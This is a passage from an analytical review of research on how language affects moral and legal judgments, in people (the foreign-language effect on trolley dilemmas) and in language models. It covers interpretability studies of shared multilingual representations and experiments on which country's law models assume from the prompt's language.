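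In the first experiment, 317 people in the United States, Korea, France and Israel read the footbridge version. The researchers randomly assigned each person to their native language or to a foreign one, which they had started learning at 14 on average. In their native language, 20% chose to push the man, compared with 33% in the foreign language. The largest gap, 10% in the native language and 75% in the foreign one, came from only 18 learners of Hebrew. Without them, the figures were 21% and 31%.

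The second experiment gave both versions to 725 students, some native Spanish speakers who had learned English and the rest native English speakers who had learned Spanish. The table shows the share who chose to sacrifice one person.

| | Native language | Foreign language |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, Spanish speakers | 19% | 47% |
| Footbridge, English speakers | 18% | 40% |
| Footbridge, everyone | 18% | 44% |
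| Switch, everyone | 81% | 80% |

Spanish speakers were more willing to push the man when the dilemma was in English, and English speakers were more willing when it was in Spanish. The effect therefore can't come from one language or its culture being more utilitarian.

Guessing by students who struggled with the language can't explain the result either. About 81% of students would have had to guess to raise the footbridge figure from 18% to 44%. That much guessing would also have cut the switch figure from 81% to about 56%, but that figure barely changed.

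Whole classes answered in the same language, so differences between classes could explain some of the 26-point gap. The first experiment, which assigned a language to each person individually, found a gap half as large.

### Why a foreign language might matter

Costa and colleagues think that a foreign language dulls emotion. On this account, the thought of shoving a man to his death upsets people and makes them more likely to refuse, but it upsets them less in a language they learned at school. Flipping a switch is less upsetting, so there is little emotion to dull.

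Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, tested the emotion account by asking people how distressed they felt. In one study, 152 native Chinese speakers read both dilemmas in either Chinese or English. The share who would push the man rose from 9.7% in Chinese to 22.2% in English, while the share who would flip the switch stayed at about 57%. Distress was lower in English, at 4.88 on a seven-point scale against 5.38 in Chinese. But it fell for both dilemmas, and the change in judgment did not come from the people who felt less distress. The switch dilemma was also the more distressing one. The emotion account does not easily explain these results, although participants rated their feelings only after giving their answers.

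Geipel and colleagues suggest instead that a foreign language makes social and moral rules harder to bring to mind. Children learn rules such as "don't hit" through reprimands in their native language, and people recall memories more easily in the language in which they formed them. These childhood rules cover pushing someone but not operating a railway switch.

They proposed this partly to explain the results of a study of 72 German speakers, which was designed to test whether the effect is limited to emotional dilemmas like the footbridge. In one dilemma, which involves a rule but little emotion, a person short of money finds a rich stranger's wallet and considers keeping the cash. Participants rated this 0.52 points more acceptable in English than in German on a seven-point scale, almost the same as the 0.51-point difference for the footbridge, which also breaks a rule. The account would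 also explain why the switch, with a difference of 0.20, showed no clear effect. However, they also reported no effect for a dilemma about smothering a crying baby to save a group in hiding, where the difference was 0.45. The study was too small to establish that the effect differed between any of these dilemmas.

Another account holds that a foreign language makes people think harder. Cipolletti, McFarlane and Weissglass argue in *The Moral Foreign-Language Effect* that it activates systematic reasoning. Costa and colleagues found some support for this in a short test of logical puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Of those who took it in a foreign language, 60% solved at least one of the three puzzles, compared with 47% in their native language. But Hayakawa (2017), in *Why Using a Foreign Language Changes Our Choices*, lists two other studies that found no such advantage. In a third, people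 using a foreign language were more likely to answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark. (It was Noah.)

If a foreign language makes people think harder, they should care more about outcomes, but if it makes them feel less or forget the rules, they should care less about prohibitions. Ordinary dilemmas can't separate these effects, because either one makes people more willing to push the man.

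Hayakawa separated them by adding dilemmas in which the harm isn't worth it, such as killing one person to spare five a mild injury. Let R₁ be the share of harmful actions that someone rejects when the harm isn't worth it, and R₂ the share they reject when it would save more lives. Then

U = R₁ − R₂

D = R₂ / (1 − U)

U measures how much a person's answers depend on outcomes. D measures how often they reject harm when outcomes don't settle the answer, and it represents commitment to the rule. Hayakawa calculated both for 1,277 people in six experiments. *Thinking more or feeling less?*, by Hayakawa, Tannenbaum and colleagues, also reports these experiments.

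Concern for moral rules (D) was 0.24 standard deviations lower in the foreign language, and concern for outcomes (U) was 0.25 lower. Hayakawa concludes that people feel less in a foreign language, and that the effort of using one may separately explain the fall in U.

Random answering may also explain the lower scores. In these experiments, foreign-language readers were no more willing than native readers to sacrifice one person for several, so the familiar effect did not appear. If native readers reject 90% of the pointless harms and 50% of the useful ones, and a tenth of the foreign-language answers are coin tosses, the foreign-language figures become 86% and 50%. U then falls from 0.40 to 0.36 and D from 0.83 to 0.78 without any change in values. Hayakawa required participants to pass a reading question and translate one of the dilemmas, which should have limited guessing but may not have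 eliminated it.

### Size and reliability

The largest pooled estimate comes from *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which combined 46 samples totaling 9,672 people. It measured the effect as the difference between the two language groups divided by the spread of individual answers, a scale on which 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium. The overall effect was 0.23. It was 0.32 for personal dilemmas like the footbridge, where the harm is up close, and about 0.1 for impersonal dilemmas like the switch, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

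An effect of 0.32 would raise the share of people who would push the man from 20% to about 31%. The second experiment by Costa and colleagues corresponds to an effect of about 0.7, so its result is not typical of these studies.

The result for impersonal dilemmas also depends on the response format. The effect was 0.05 when people answered yes or no and 0.27 when they used a rating scale. A foreign language may therefore shift opinions on the switch dilemma as well, but not enough to change many people's yes-or-no answers.

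*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of moral-dilemma research, is more sceptical. It cites a meta-analysis in which even the effect for personal dilemmas was below the usual threshold for a small effect. It also pools five studies that used a method related to Hayakawa's to separate concern for consequences, concern for norms and a general preference for doing nothing. Using a foreign language had no significant effect on any of the three, with all correlations between −0.06 and 0.02.

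Some of the inconsistency may depend on how well people know the foreign language. In the second experiment by Costa and colleagues, the footbridge gap was 32 points for students who rated their skills below average and 20 points for the others. A thesis, *Wait, Did I Do That?*, found no effect of language on people's first choices among 119 German and 68 Dutch speakers with excellent English. According to Khandelwal and colleagues, Čavar and Tytus found in 2018 that both proficiency and acculturation, or being at home in the culture of the foreign language, may make people less utilitarian in that language.

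The pooled evidence on whether proficiency matters is mixed. *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) confirmed the foreign-language effect for the footbridge dilemma and found that more proficient speakers were less likely to make the utilitarian choice. *The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi, Gatti and colleagues, 2021) found that proficiency made no difference but the similarity between the two languages did. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (2024), a review of 57 studies, concludes that proficiency matters for personal dilemmas and rarely for impersonal ones.

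Geipel and colleagues also report that people with lower proficiency were more willing to push the man. However, they gave everyone who read the dilemma in their native language the maximum proficiency score. The correlation therefore partly reflects the difference between native-language and foreign-language readers, and is weak evidence about whether better English brings a Chinese speaker's answers closer to those given in Chinese.

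### Blame, crime and the law

People ask models who behaved badly more often than they ask about trams. In another study from 2015, described in Nautilus' *The Hidden Connection Between Morality and Language*, Geipel gave students stories about taboo acts, including a brother and sister who have consensual, protected sex and keep it secret. The students judged the acts less harshly in a second language. Hayakawa reports that the same study found more leniency towards everyday wrongs, such as selling someone a defective car. The effect remained when the researchers said the characters were the readers' compatriots, so it wasn't only because readers assumed that a story in English was about foreigners. Lower distress helped explain the leniency, unlike in the footbridge study.

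Across studies, though, the effect size for everyday moral stories was only 0.12, which Zhu and colleagues count as no effect. It would change a 50% condemnation rate by about five percentage points.

Such findings don't transfer easily to courts. Costa and colleagues mention immigrants who serve on juries in a foreign language, but none of their participants decided a case. A juror has to apply a legal standard to evidence after hours of argument and discussion. Leniency towards a story about a defective car might carry over to a fraud trial, but the dilemma experiments can't show that it does.

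### Looking for the same effect in a model

The nearest thing a model has to a native language is the one that dominates its training text, which is usually English. But a model has no childhood language, and nobody has established that it has emotions that a foreign language could dull. A model that is more lenient in Chinese than in English is therefore only loosely comparable to a person judging in a foreign language.

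The rule-based account is easier to apply to AI models. If developers collect most of their feedback on a model's answers in English, the model might learn a prohibition more firmly in English than in Korean. This is speculative but testable.

To match the effect that Costa and colleagues found, a model would have to endorse pushing the man more often in its weaker languages, with little or no change in its answers about the switch. The gap should shrink in languages with more training text. It should also reverse for a model trained mainly on another language, as it did when the researchers changed the foreign language from Spanish to English. That last test is hard to run because even Alibaba's Qwen 3 appears to have learned mostly from English.

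Researchers would also have to rule out poor comprehension, since the answers of a model that misreads Swahili will drift towards an even split, making it look more utilitarian on the footbridge dilemma. Hayakawa's questions about pointless harms would help, because a model that understands them should keep rejecting those harms. Researchers would need new dilemmas too, since models have probably been trained on many discussions of the originals.

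The multilingual dilemma studies that cite the effect did not run this test. The self-driving car scenarios have no equivalent of pushing someone by hand, and Li and colleagues compared only English and Chinese, on everyday stories. One result is thin evidence of the opposite effect. In the explanations Farid and colleagues analysed, Hindi, the models' weakest language, was the only one in which duty-based reasoning outweighed utilitarian reasoning.

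A person who has answered the footbridge dilemma in Spanish will remember it when asked again in English, so Costa, Geipel and Hayakawa tested each person in only one language. Their results are differences between groups and can't be read as flip rates. If the same students had answered in both languages, rates of 18% and 44% could mean that anywhere from 26% to 62% of them changed their answer. Models have an advantage as subjects here, because they can answer the same item in every language without remembering earlier attempts.

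### Using the human figures

The human studies can still help gauge the size of average shifts. On the Reddit stories, the models Li and colleagues tested were on average about six points more lenient in Chinese. In the units of the meta-analysis, that is an effect of about 0.14, close to the 0.12 for people judging everyday stories. But Ernie's 24-point drop is an effect of at least 0.5, well above the human average even for the footbridge dilemma. The comparison is rough because the human figure is for native versus foreign languages, while the model figure is for English versus Chinese.

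So a small average shift between languages is not, by itself, a sign that a model judges differently from people, but it is still a flaw. Costa and colleagues argue that, even for people, a moral decision should not depend on whether the language is native or foreign. People can also make some allowance for the shift when they notice that they are working in a weaker language, by asking for an interpreter or more time. Someone reading a model's fluent Hindi can't tell from the text that the model may be weaker in that language.

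## English and shared representations inside the model

Psychologists have to infer how a foreign language affects someone's judgment from that person's answers. Researchers studying a language model can also examine the calculations behind its answers if they have access to its internals. Most of this work therefore uses models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama.

If a model converts every language into one internal form before working out an answer, its English and Hindi answers come from much the same process, and we should expect them to agree. If that internal form also resembles English, assumptions from English text may affect verdicts in every language. The English pivoting hypothesis combines both claims, but each needs its own evidence, because a model could share concepts between languages without those concepts resembling English.

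### How a French word becomes a Chinese one

A model turns each token of the prompt into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector, which researchers call the hidden state:

state after layer j = state after layer j − 1 + what layer j adds

After the last layer, the model compares the hidden state with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens whose vectors match better get higher probabilities. The logit lens applies this step to the hidden state from an earlier layer, such as layer 50, and reads off the most probable next token.

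*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applies the logit lens to Llama 2. One of its prompts, which contains no English, gives four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by *fleur* (flower) and a blank for the Chinese. The correct next token is 花.

The largest version of the model has 80 layers. On translations into Chinese like this one, the lens showed almost nothing in layers 1 to 40. The entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread, was about 14 bits, compared with about 15 if all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary were equally likely. In layers 41 to 70 the entropy fell to 1 or 2 bits, equivalent to two to four equally likely candidates, and the English word was the most likely. The Chinese word became more likely than the English one only in the last ten layers.

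English also came first in most languages when the model only had to copy a word. Chinese was an exception, possibly because every Chinese test word was a single token, compared with 13% of the Russian ones.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that when Llama 2 translates *fleur* into Chinese, its middle layers hold a concept of a flower that lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one, because the model saw much more English in training. They don't conclude that the model translates the word into English first. By their measure, the middle states matched the vocabulary only about 20% as strongly as the vocabulary's own vectors match one another. So most of each state had little to do with choosing the next word, and the lens can't show what that part was for.

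### Whole sentences and other models

Schut and colleagues had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote in French about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English first, but the grammatical words *du* and *le* did not. For Mandarin, the share of words that appeared in English first ranged from 41% in Aya 23, which its developers trained on 23 languages, to 71% in Gemma 2, which Schut and colleagues list as trained on English alone.

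The language that appears in the middle layers also depends on the training text. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, compared the English-dominant Llama models with the Chinese-dominant Baichuan 2. Llama's middle layers looked English when it processed Chinese, while Baichuan 2's looked Chinese when it processed English. In BLOOM, which was trained on a fairly balanced mix of languages, no language stood out, and the lens mostly returned symbols with no clear meaning.

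### Evidence that concepts are shared

Wu and colleagues also tested for shared representations without turning the model's states into words. They took 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations and measured how similar the model's states were for each pair. In the middle layers, a sentence was clearly closer to its own translation than to an unrelated sentence. This was true even of BLOOM, which has no dominant language, so the sharing doesn't depend on having one.

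Similar states might still play no part in producing the answer. Researchers test this with activation patching, in which they copy a hidden state from one run of the model into another and observe how the output changes. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) ran the smallest Llama 2, which has 32 layers, on two prompts. One asked the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the other to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They then copied the state at the last token of the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time.

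Copying a layer up to layer 11 left the model's answer as "lemon" in Chinese. Copying a layer between 12 and 16 changed the answer to *limone*, Italian for "lemon", and copying one from about layer 17 onward changed it to *libro*, Italian for "book". The output language had entered the state before the concept did, and the model could combine the language of one prompt with the concept of the other.

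This doesn't show that the concept is the same in every language, since the model might represent "book" separately in German and French and translate between the two. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the model's internal states for one concept over prompts in five input languages and inserted the average into a French-to-Chinese prompt. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average should have been incoherent. Instead, the model became more likely to produce the right Chinese word. Averaging over different prompts in a single language pair did not produce this improvement. The result also held for five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23.

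The test words were simple, such as "lemon", and Dumas and colleagues point out that they didn't study concepts tied to one language, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods. Many moral concepts may also be tied to one language. The Chinese *xiao*, which covers what children owe their parents, has no everyday English equivalent, and these experiments don't show that a model represents it the same way in both languages.

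*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers broke the model's calculations into features, internal patterns that each respond to something recognisable. Anthropic reports that English, French and Chinese prompts activate some of the same features. Language-specific features mostly appear near the input and the output, with shared ones in between. The researchers could swap the task (from finding an antonym to finding a synonym), the word in question (from "small" to "hot") or the language. Each swap needed about the same strength of intervention in every language, which is what we would expect if the languages use the same features.

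The proportion of features shared across languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in smaller models. If this trend continues, stronger models will give the same judgment in different languages more often, partly because they will use more of the same internal computation for each language.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained models on different proportions of English to test what causes languages to share representations. Shared representations formed even without English or any other dominant language.

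### Whether the shared form is English

The evidence is weaker here because much of it comes from the logit lens. The lens can only return tokens from the vocabulary, so it returns some word even for a state that belongs to no language. If the nearest word is usually English, a language-neutral concept will look English.

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared different ways of reading the same hidden states, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. The logit lens gave English a large share of the probability. The tuned lens, which first adjusts each state to resemble a final-layer state, favoured the languages of the task. A third method also favoured the task languages. It groups states recorded from text in each language into clusters and finds which cluster a new state most resembles, without converting the state into words. The gap between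 methods was widest for moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1.

These results don't rule out a role for English. Wendler and colleagues had avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to predict the model's final output. If a model does use English as an intermediate step in producing Chinese, the tuned lens will tend to hide that step. The clustering method may be picking up the script or the topic, although Bayazit and colleagues found similar results across subjects. They say they can't determine which method, if any, best reflects the model's internal computation.

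Steering offers a check that doesn't involve reading states at all. A researcher subtracts the state for one word from the state for another and adds the difference to the model's states as it writes:

new state = old state + γ × (state for "love" − state for "hate")

Schut and colleagues tried to steer sentences in several languages towards a chosen topic, using vectors made from English text or from text in the other languages. The English vectors generally worked best, even when the output was in another language. The researchers argue that if the model's internal representations were language-neutral, vectors from every language should work about equally well.

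Wu and colleagues used vectors for "good" and "bad" to change the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text. English vectors worked about as well as native ones, which fits a language-neutral representation better than an English-based one. Where English vectors do work better, the reason may be that the model was trained on far more English and so has a cleaner vector for "animal" than for the Dutch *huisdier*.

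In the newest experiment, Qian and Scherrer (2026, *Language Defaults Before Content*) took sentences that a model translated well in one language direction and badly in another, and patched the bad run by copying in states from the good one. The table gives the layer at which copying a state began to have each effect.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 34 | 32 | 32 |
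| Output switches to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content of the good run carries over | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Output switches between closely related languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |

In Gemma, copying a state from an unrelated sentence switched the output to English just as well as copying one from the same sentence, so the signal did not depend on content. Qian and Scherrer read this as an English default that comes before the content and later gives way to the target language. But the copied states came from runs that had asked for an English translation, so they may simply have carried that request. The better evidence for a default is that switches to other languages behaved differently. Most came at layers 22 to 24 in Gemma, and they worked less often. Copying states from a Chinese translation into a Khmer one produced Chinese in at most 44% of cases, while switches to English worked in 68% to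 94%.

The evidence that models share concepts across languages is good, at least for ordinary words and facts. It comes from several methods and holds in models with and without a dominant language. The evidence that these shared concepts take an English form is reasonable for models trained mostly on English, but its strength depends on the model and the method. In tests by Bayazit and colleagues, English was a strong competitor in Llama 2 and a much weaker one in Apertus, a more multilingual model of about the same size.

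### How shared concepts can give different verdicts

A model that shares concepts across languages can still rule against the parents in English and for them in Chinese. The last layers are one place where the languages separate. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* shows that changing a few language features there is enough to change the output language.

Jinnai found something similar after training a model to reason in Japanese. Through most layers, the trained model's internal states looked much like the original model's. They diverged only in the last few layers, where the original model shifted toward English tokens and the trained model toward non-English ones. The comparison covered only the first token of the reasoning, and Jinnai describes the logit lens evidence as suggestive, not causal.

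A difference confined to the last layers can still affect a model's later reasoning, because that reasoning depends on the words the model has already written. If the last layers turn a shared notion of fairness into *gerecht*, the rest of the German reasoning builds on a word closer to "just" than to "fair". This may partly explain why Li and colleagues found that the reasoning language shifted the average severity of verdicts more than the input language did.

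Unequal skill can separate the languages much earlier. Qian and Scherrer also used reading-comprehension questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. Copying the state from the successful run at layer 16 gave the right answer 22% of the time, and copying it at layer 17 gave the right answer 71% of the time. With a state from an unrelated question, accuracy stayed at about 26%, which is what guessing among four options would give. The later layers could evidently use a good state when they had one, but in the weaker language the model had failed to produce it. (By layer 17 the state may already have contained the answer, so this doesn't show which step went wrong.)

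The same gap between languages appears in math problems. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), models reached correct answers earlier and more reliably in languages with plenty of training text, and their internal states for those languages were more similar to the English ones. The shared layers may therefore receive a poorer representation of a dilemma in Hindi than of the same dilemma in Spanish.

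Finally, the language of the prompt stays in the hidden state and can influence what the model does with the concepts. Schut and colleagues could blend the Dutch and English states for a question about a capital city without much loss of accuracy, which suggests that a state is roughly a sum of content and language. Suppose that this is also true of a moral story, with content s and language ℓ, and that the model gives a harsh verdict when some weighted score w is high. Then

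score = w · (s + ℓ) = w · s + w · ℓ

The first term depends only on the story and the second only on the language, so changing the language makes the model stricter or more lenient on every story by the same amount and doesn't change how it ranks them. Baidu's Ernie behaved a little like this in the study by Li and colleagues. It became much more lenient in Chinese but kept roughly the same moral priorities.

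The sum is only a sketch, and nobody has tested it on moral stories. It also can't explain why many verdicts change in the opposite direction from the average. Those changes would require language and content to interact. For example, a Chinese prompt might lead the model to use different facts for a story about in-laws than for one about a landlord. There is some evidence of such an interaction for factual questions. Schut and colleagues cite 2025 work by Fierro and others, who found that models gather information about a subject in much the same way in every language, but the step that extracts the answer depends on the language.

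### No direct test on moral judgments

No published study appears to apply these methods to moral or legal verdicts in several languages. Li and colleagues worked from the models' outputs, and Farid and colleagues used both outputs and a search of training text, but neither team examined hidden states. The closest work is the sentiment steering by Wu and colleagues, though a bad review is very different from a moral condemnation.

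The experiment would be fairly easy to run on an open model. A researcher could take a story that gets opposite verdicts in English and Chinese, copy the English states into the Chinese run layer by layer, and see at which layers the verdict changes. States from an unrelated English story would serve as a control. If they changed the verdict just as often, the cause would be a general effect of English, as in the sum above. If only states from the matching story changed it, the model would have represented that story differently in Chinese.

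### Why agreement is partly built in

Dumas and colleagues note that when developers train a model to be safe or to follow instructions using only English examples, the new behaviour carries over to other languages, and they suggest that shared concepts would explain it. This saves developers from repeating the work in every language, but a questionable attitude towards, say, debts between relatives could spread in the same way. The model would then express that attitude in English, Spanish and Korean, and a user who compared the three answers would find that they agreed.

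Answers in different languages are therefore not independent, and counting them as if they were overstates the evidence, more so the more often their errors coincide. The overlap probably varies between pairs of languages. If the model's internal states for Spanish are closer to those for English than its states for Hindi are, agreement between English and Spanish is more likely to come from shared representations. Agreement between English and Hindi would then be somewhat better evidence, provided the model understood the Hindi.

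## Prompt language as a cue to whose law applies

Shared representations can't make a model's legal answers agree across languages if the model applies one country's law to a question in English and another's to the same question in Chinese. This can happen because people often leave out the country when they ask legal questions. For example, the answer to "How much notice does my landlord have to give me?" is different in Berlin and Boston. A local lawyer knows which rules apply, but a chatbot has only the text, and the language of that text is one of the few clues to where the user lives.

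We can split the probability of an answer into two parts:

P(answer | language) = Σ P(country | language) × P(answer | country, language)

The sum runs over the countries the question might be about. The first factor is the model's guess about which country's law applies, and the second is how it answers once the country is settled. Suppose a model answers yes to some question 70% of the time under German law and 10% under Italian law, whichever language it reads. If it applies German law 95% of the time when prompted in German and Italian law otherwise, and the reverse when prompted in Italian, it will answer yes 67% of the time in German and 13% in Italian. The model applies each country's law the same way in both languages, even though the 54-point gap looks like a serious inconsistency.

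### How good a clue the language is

Some prompt languages nearly always indicate which country's law applies. Most people who write in Japanese live in Japan, so someone who asks in Japanese when the tax year ends probably wants the Japanese date. This inference fails for people who have moved, such as a Chinese student in Boston who asks in Chinese about a lease that falls under Massachusetts law.

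Prompt language also fails as a cue when several countries share a language. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) note that French is an official language in 29 countries. They wrote 44 short questions on topics such as the legal drinking age and the emergency phone number, had annotators translate them into 12 languages, and collected the correct answers for 49 places. They put the questions to 32 models without naming a country. In Spanish, the models favoured the correct answers for the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over those for Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador, so a Honduran who asks in Spanish is more likely than a Mexican to get another country's rule. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Congo and Mali. Larger populations explained part of these preferences.

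Across the 11 languages other than English, about 50% of responses included the American answer. Only 26% would be expected to include it by coincidence, because local law sometimes matches American law (Indonesia, for example, has the same drinking age as the United States). The largest group, 17.5% of responses, gave the local answer and added the American one unprompted. Another 6.5% gave the American answer instead of the local one.

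This measure counts any response that mentions the American answer, so a model that lists answers for more countries tends to look more biased. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, the stage of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. The more answers a model listed after tuning, the more its score on this measure rose, with a correlation of 0.95.

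### Sixty questions without a country

Wang and Suresh focused on law and public administration. Their 60 prompts are short phrases such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", each in English and Chinese. Four American and three Chinese models answered them under three conditions: no system prompt (instructions a developer places before the user's text), a system prompt asking for a helpful, direct and concise answer, and one asking for only the single best answer. A bilingual annotator, who could not see which model had written each answer, labelled all 2,520 answers by the country whose rules they used. The table pools the seven models.

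| System prompt | Input language | American rules | Chinese rules | Another country's | Several countries' | General principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 24% | 4% | 1% | 46% | 25% |
| None | Chinese | 1% | 51% | 0% | 12% | 35% |
| Helpful | English | 25% | 1% | 1% | 28% | 45% |
| Helpful | Chinese | 1% | 45% | 0% | 10% | 44% |
| Single answer | English | 75% | 1% | 16% | 0% | 8% |
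| Single answer | Chinese | 2% | 53% | 1% | 0% | 43% |

When asked in Chinese, the models used Chinese rules about half the time regardless of the system prompt, and most of their other answers stayed general. When asked in English, they mostly compared countries or stayed general unless the system prompt demanded a single answer. With that instruction, 74.5% of answers to English inputs used American rules, while 53.3% of answers to Chinese inputs used Chinese rules.

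The developer's country mattered less than the prompt's language. When told to give a single answer in English, the three Chinese models used American rules 81% of the time, more often than the four American models (70%). All seven models leaned the same way, but to different degrees. Across the three conditions, GPT-5.4 used American rules in 25% of its English answers and Gemini 3 Flash in 54%.

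Wang and Suresh don't claim to have isolated the effect of language. Translation changes the wording, and companies may add hidden instructions to the models they host. The prompts are also much shorter than real questions, which often contain details that reveal the country. The study covers only two languages and seven models, and it doesn't measure whether anyone would act on a wrong answer. A second annotator relabelled 150 of the answers and agreed with the first on 83.3%, so the labels are fairly reliable.

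The prompts contain some clues besides language. The researchers removed the names of countries, laws and agencies, but the English prompts use American spelling and say "labor unions" where a British writer would say "trade unions". The Chinese prompts use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. One also uses the mainland's legal term for an administrative appeal, 行政复议. Repeating the test with British spelling and traditional characters would show how much of the effect comes from such details.

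### The wedding caterer

Using a different country's rules doesn't always change the outcome. Engel (2024) tested outcomes in *Experimental Comparative Law 2.0?* with one contract dispute. A caterer agrees to supply 200 guinea fowl dinners for a wedding at 90 euros each. Bird flu then breaks out, and the authorities ban deliveries of domestic poultry. Imported birds are still legal but cost more, so the caterer will deliver only if the customer pays 120 euros a head, 6,000 euros more in total. The customer refuses, arguing that the caterer bears the risk of changes in purchase prices.

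Engel gave the story to GPT-3.5 Turbo in German, English, French and Italian and asked how a court would decide, without naming a country. He collected 100 answers in each language at temperature 1. The model supported adjusting the contract in more than two-thirds of the German runs, about half of the English ones, just over a third of the French ones and almost none of the Italian ones. A rate based on 100 independent answers has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, so sampling variation can't explain the gap between German and Italian.

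Engel's first explanation is that the model had picked up differences in national contract law. The German civil code allows a contract to be amended when its basis has changed so much that one party can't reasonably be held to it. French law traditionally held people to what they had signed, until a 2016 reform let a party ask to renegotiate when an unforeseeable change makes performance excessively costly. Italian law lets a party in that position ask to end the contract. If the French texts the model learned from mostly reflect the older law, as Engel thinks possible, national law would predict the order German, French, Italian.

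The English result doesn't fit as well. Engel describes no English rule, and courts in England have no general power to rewrite a contract just because it has become more expensive to perform. A model that applied English law should have answered no far more than half the time. The story mentions euros and neighbouring EU countries, which suggests Ireland, but Irish contract law is similar. German law doesn't guarantee a yes either, since the court has to consider who bears the risk under the contract, which is the customer's argument.

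His second explanation is that the answers reflect social attitudes. In the 2017–2022 World Values Survey, people in Germany were slightly more likely than people in Britain to say that most people can be trusted, and both were much more likely to say so than people in France and Italy. Two other measures gave a broadly similar ranking, although Britain came ahead of Germany on one. This is weak evidence, because four countries will fall into any particular order by chance one time in 24, and the survey has hundreds of questions to choose from.

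Further runs of the experiment help to separate the explanations. Engel asked whether the customer could be expected to agree, whether an adjustment would be fair, and whether it would be just. French and Italian differed significantly from German and English, and from each other, on all three prompts. If national law were the whole explanation, the languages should have differed mainly when the question was about a court. German and English differed significantly only on the court prompt, so a difference in law is a more plausible explanation for that pair.

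The third explanation is the wording. Engel acknowledges that "fair" has no exact equivalent in French or Italian. He used *équitable* and *corretto*, though *corretto* is closer to "correct" or "proper". "Expected" causes a bigger problem. "The customer can be expected to agree" can mean that the customer probably will agree or that the customer ought to, and the German *kann erwartet werden* is ambiguous in the same way. The French and Italian versions mostly mean that the customer probably will agree. Since the story says that the customer refused, "no" is the natural answer there, whatever the model has learned about law or fairness.

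The Italian court prompt may also contain a mistake. In the appendix, it is identical to the Italian prompt about justice and doesn't mention a court, although the paper's list of key phrases gives a different wording. If Engel ran the prompt as printed, the Italian answers were not predictions about a court. The French court prompt doesn't have this problem, but its results did not differ significantly from the English ones. German is therefore the clearest case of a language changing the predicted judgment.

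The experiment also used an old model, the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Engel tried GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the same story in one language, but left them out because their answers varied much less from run to run and he wanted the spread of answers to stand in for the spread of opinion in a population. That reason doesn't apply to a study of consistency. A model that answers yes 100 times in German and no 100 times in Italian has no random variation but the largest possible language gap. The experiment doesn't show whether the newer models behave like that.

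### Naming the law

To test whether a gap between languages comes from the model's guess about jurisdiction, a researcher can name the governing law in every language version of the prompt. Engel considered a similar approach, telling the model that it was a judge in a particular country, but decided against it because the model might not know enough about each country's law. Changing the language has the same problem if differences in law drive the results.

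For the caterer, the two possibilities predict different results:

| Law named in both prompts | If language only affects the guess about the country | If language also affects the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| None | More yeses in German than in Italian | More yeses in German than in Italian |
| German law | Same rate of yeses in both | Rates still differ |
| Italian law | Same rate of yeses in both, lower than under German law | Rates still differ |

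The test needs prompts that name German law and prompts that name Italian law. If the researcher named only German law and the gap disappeared, it might be because mentioning any specific law makes the model more likely to answer yes. If the answers also change when Italian law replaces German law, the model is probably responding to the law itself. A gap that remains after naming the law could come from a mistranslated legal term, weaker knowledge of that law in one of the languages, or a real inconsistency in judgment.

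No published study appears to have run this full test on legal verdicts. In the closest one, *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), Alrajeh asked three models which article of a named law covers a given matter. The study used 60 questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, and 60 about Saudi Arabia's equivalent, all in both Arabic and English. Because of limits on free accounts, it collected only 372 of the 720 planned answers.

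The models' accuracy depended much more on the law than on the language. On direct questions about which article applies, they were right 94% to 100% of the time for the GDPR and 7% to 40% of the time for the Saudi law. Overall, GPT-OSS scored 55% in English and 64% in Arabic, while Nemotron scored 63% in English and 58% in Arabic. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did better in English, but that result is based on only 55 answers. When the models cited the wrong article for the Saudi law, they did not seem to be using European law instead. On trick questions about rights that exist only in the GDPR, none of the 15 answers gave the GDPR's article number.

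This suggests that language matters less once the prompt names the law, but the test was incomplete. No version of the prompt left out the law, so we can't tell whether naming it narrowed a gap between languages. Finding the right article is also different from deciding a dispute, and equal accuracy across languages can hide individual answers that change with the language. With only about 80 answers per language for each of the two larger models, a true gap of 10 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

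*TW-LegalBench* (2026) includes multiple-choice questions on Taiwanese law that Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated into English and simplified Chinese. GPT-4o's overall accuracy was similar in all versions, even though the simplified script could have suggested mainland law. The results varied between areas of law, partly because some legal terms translate better than others.

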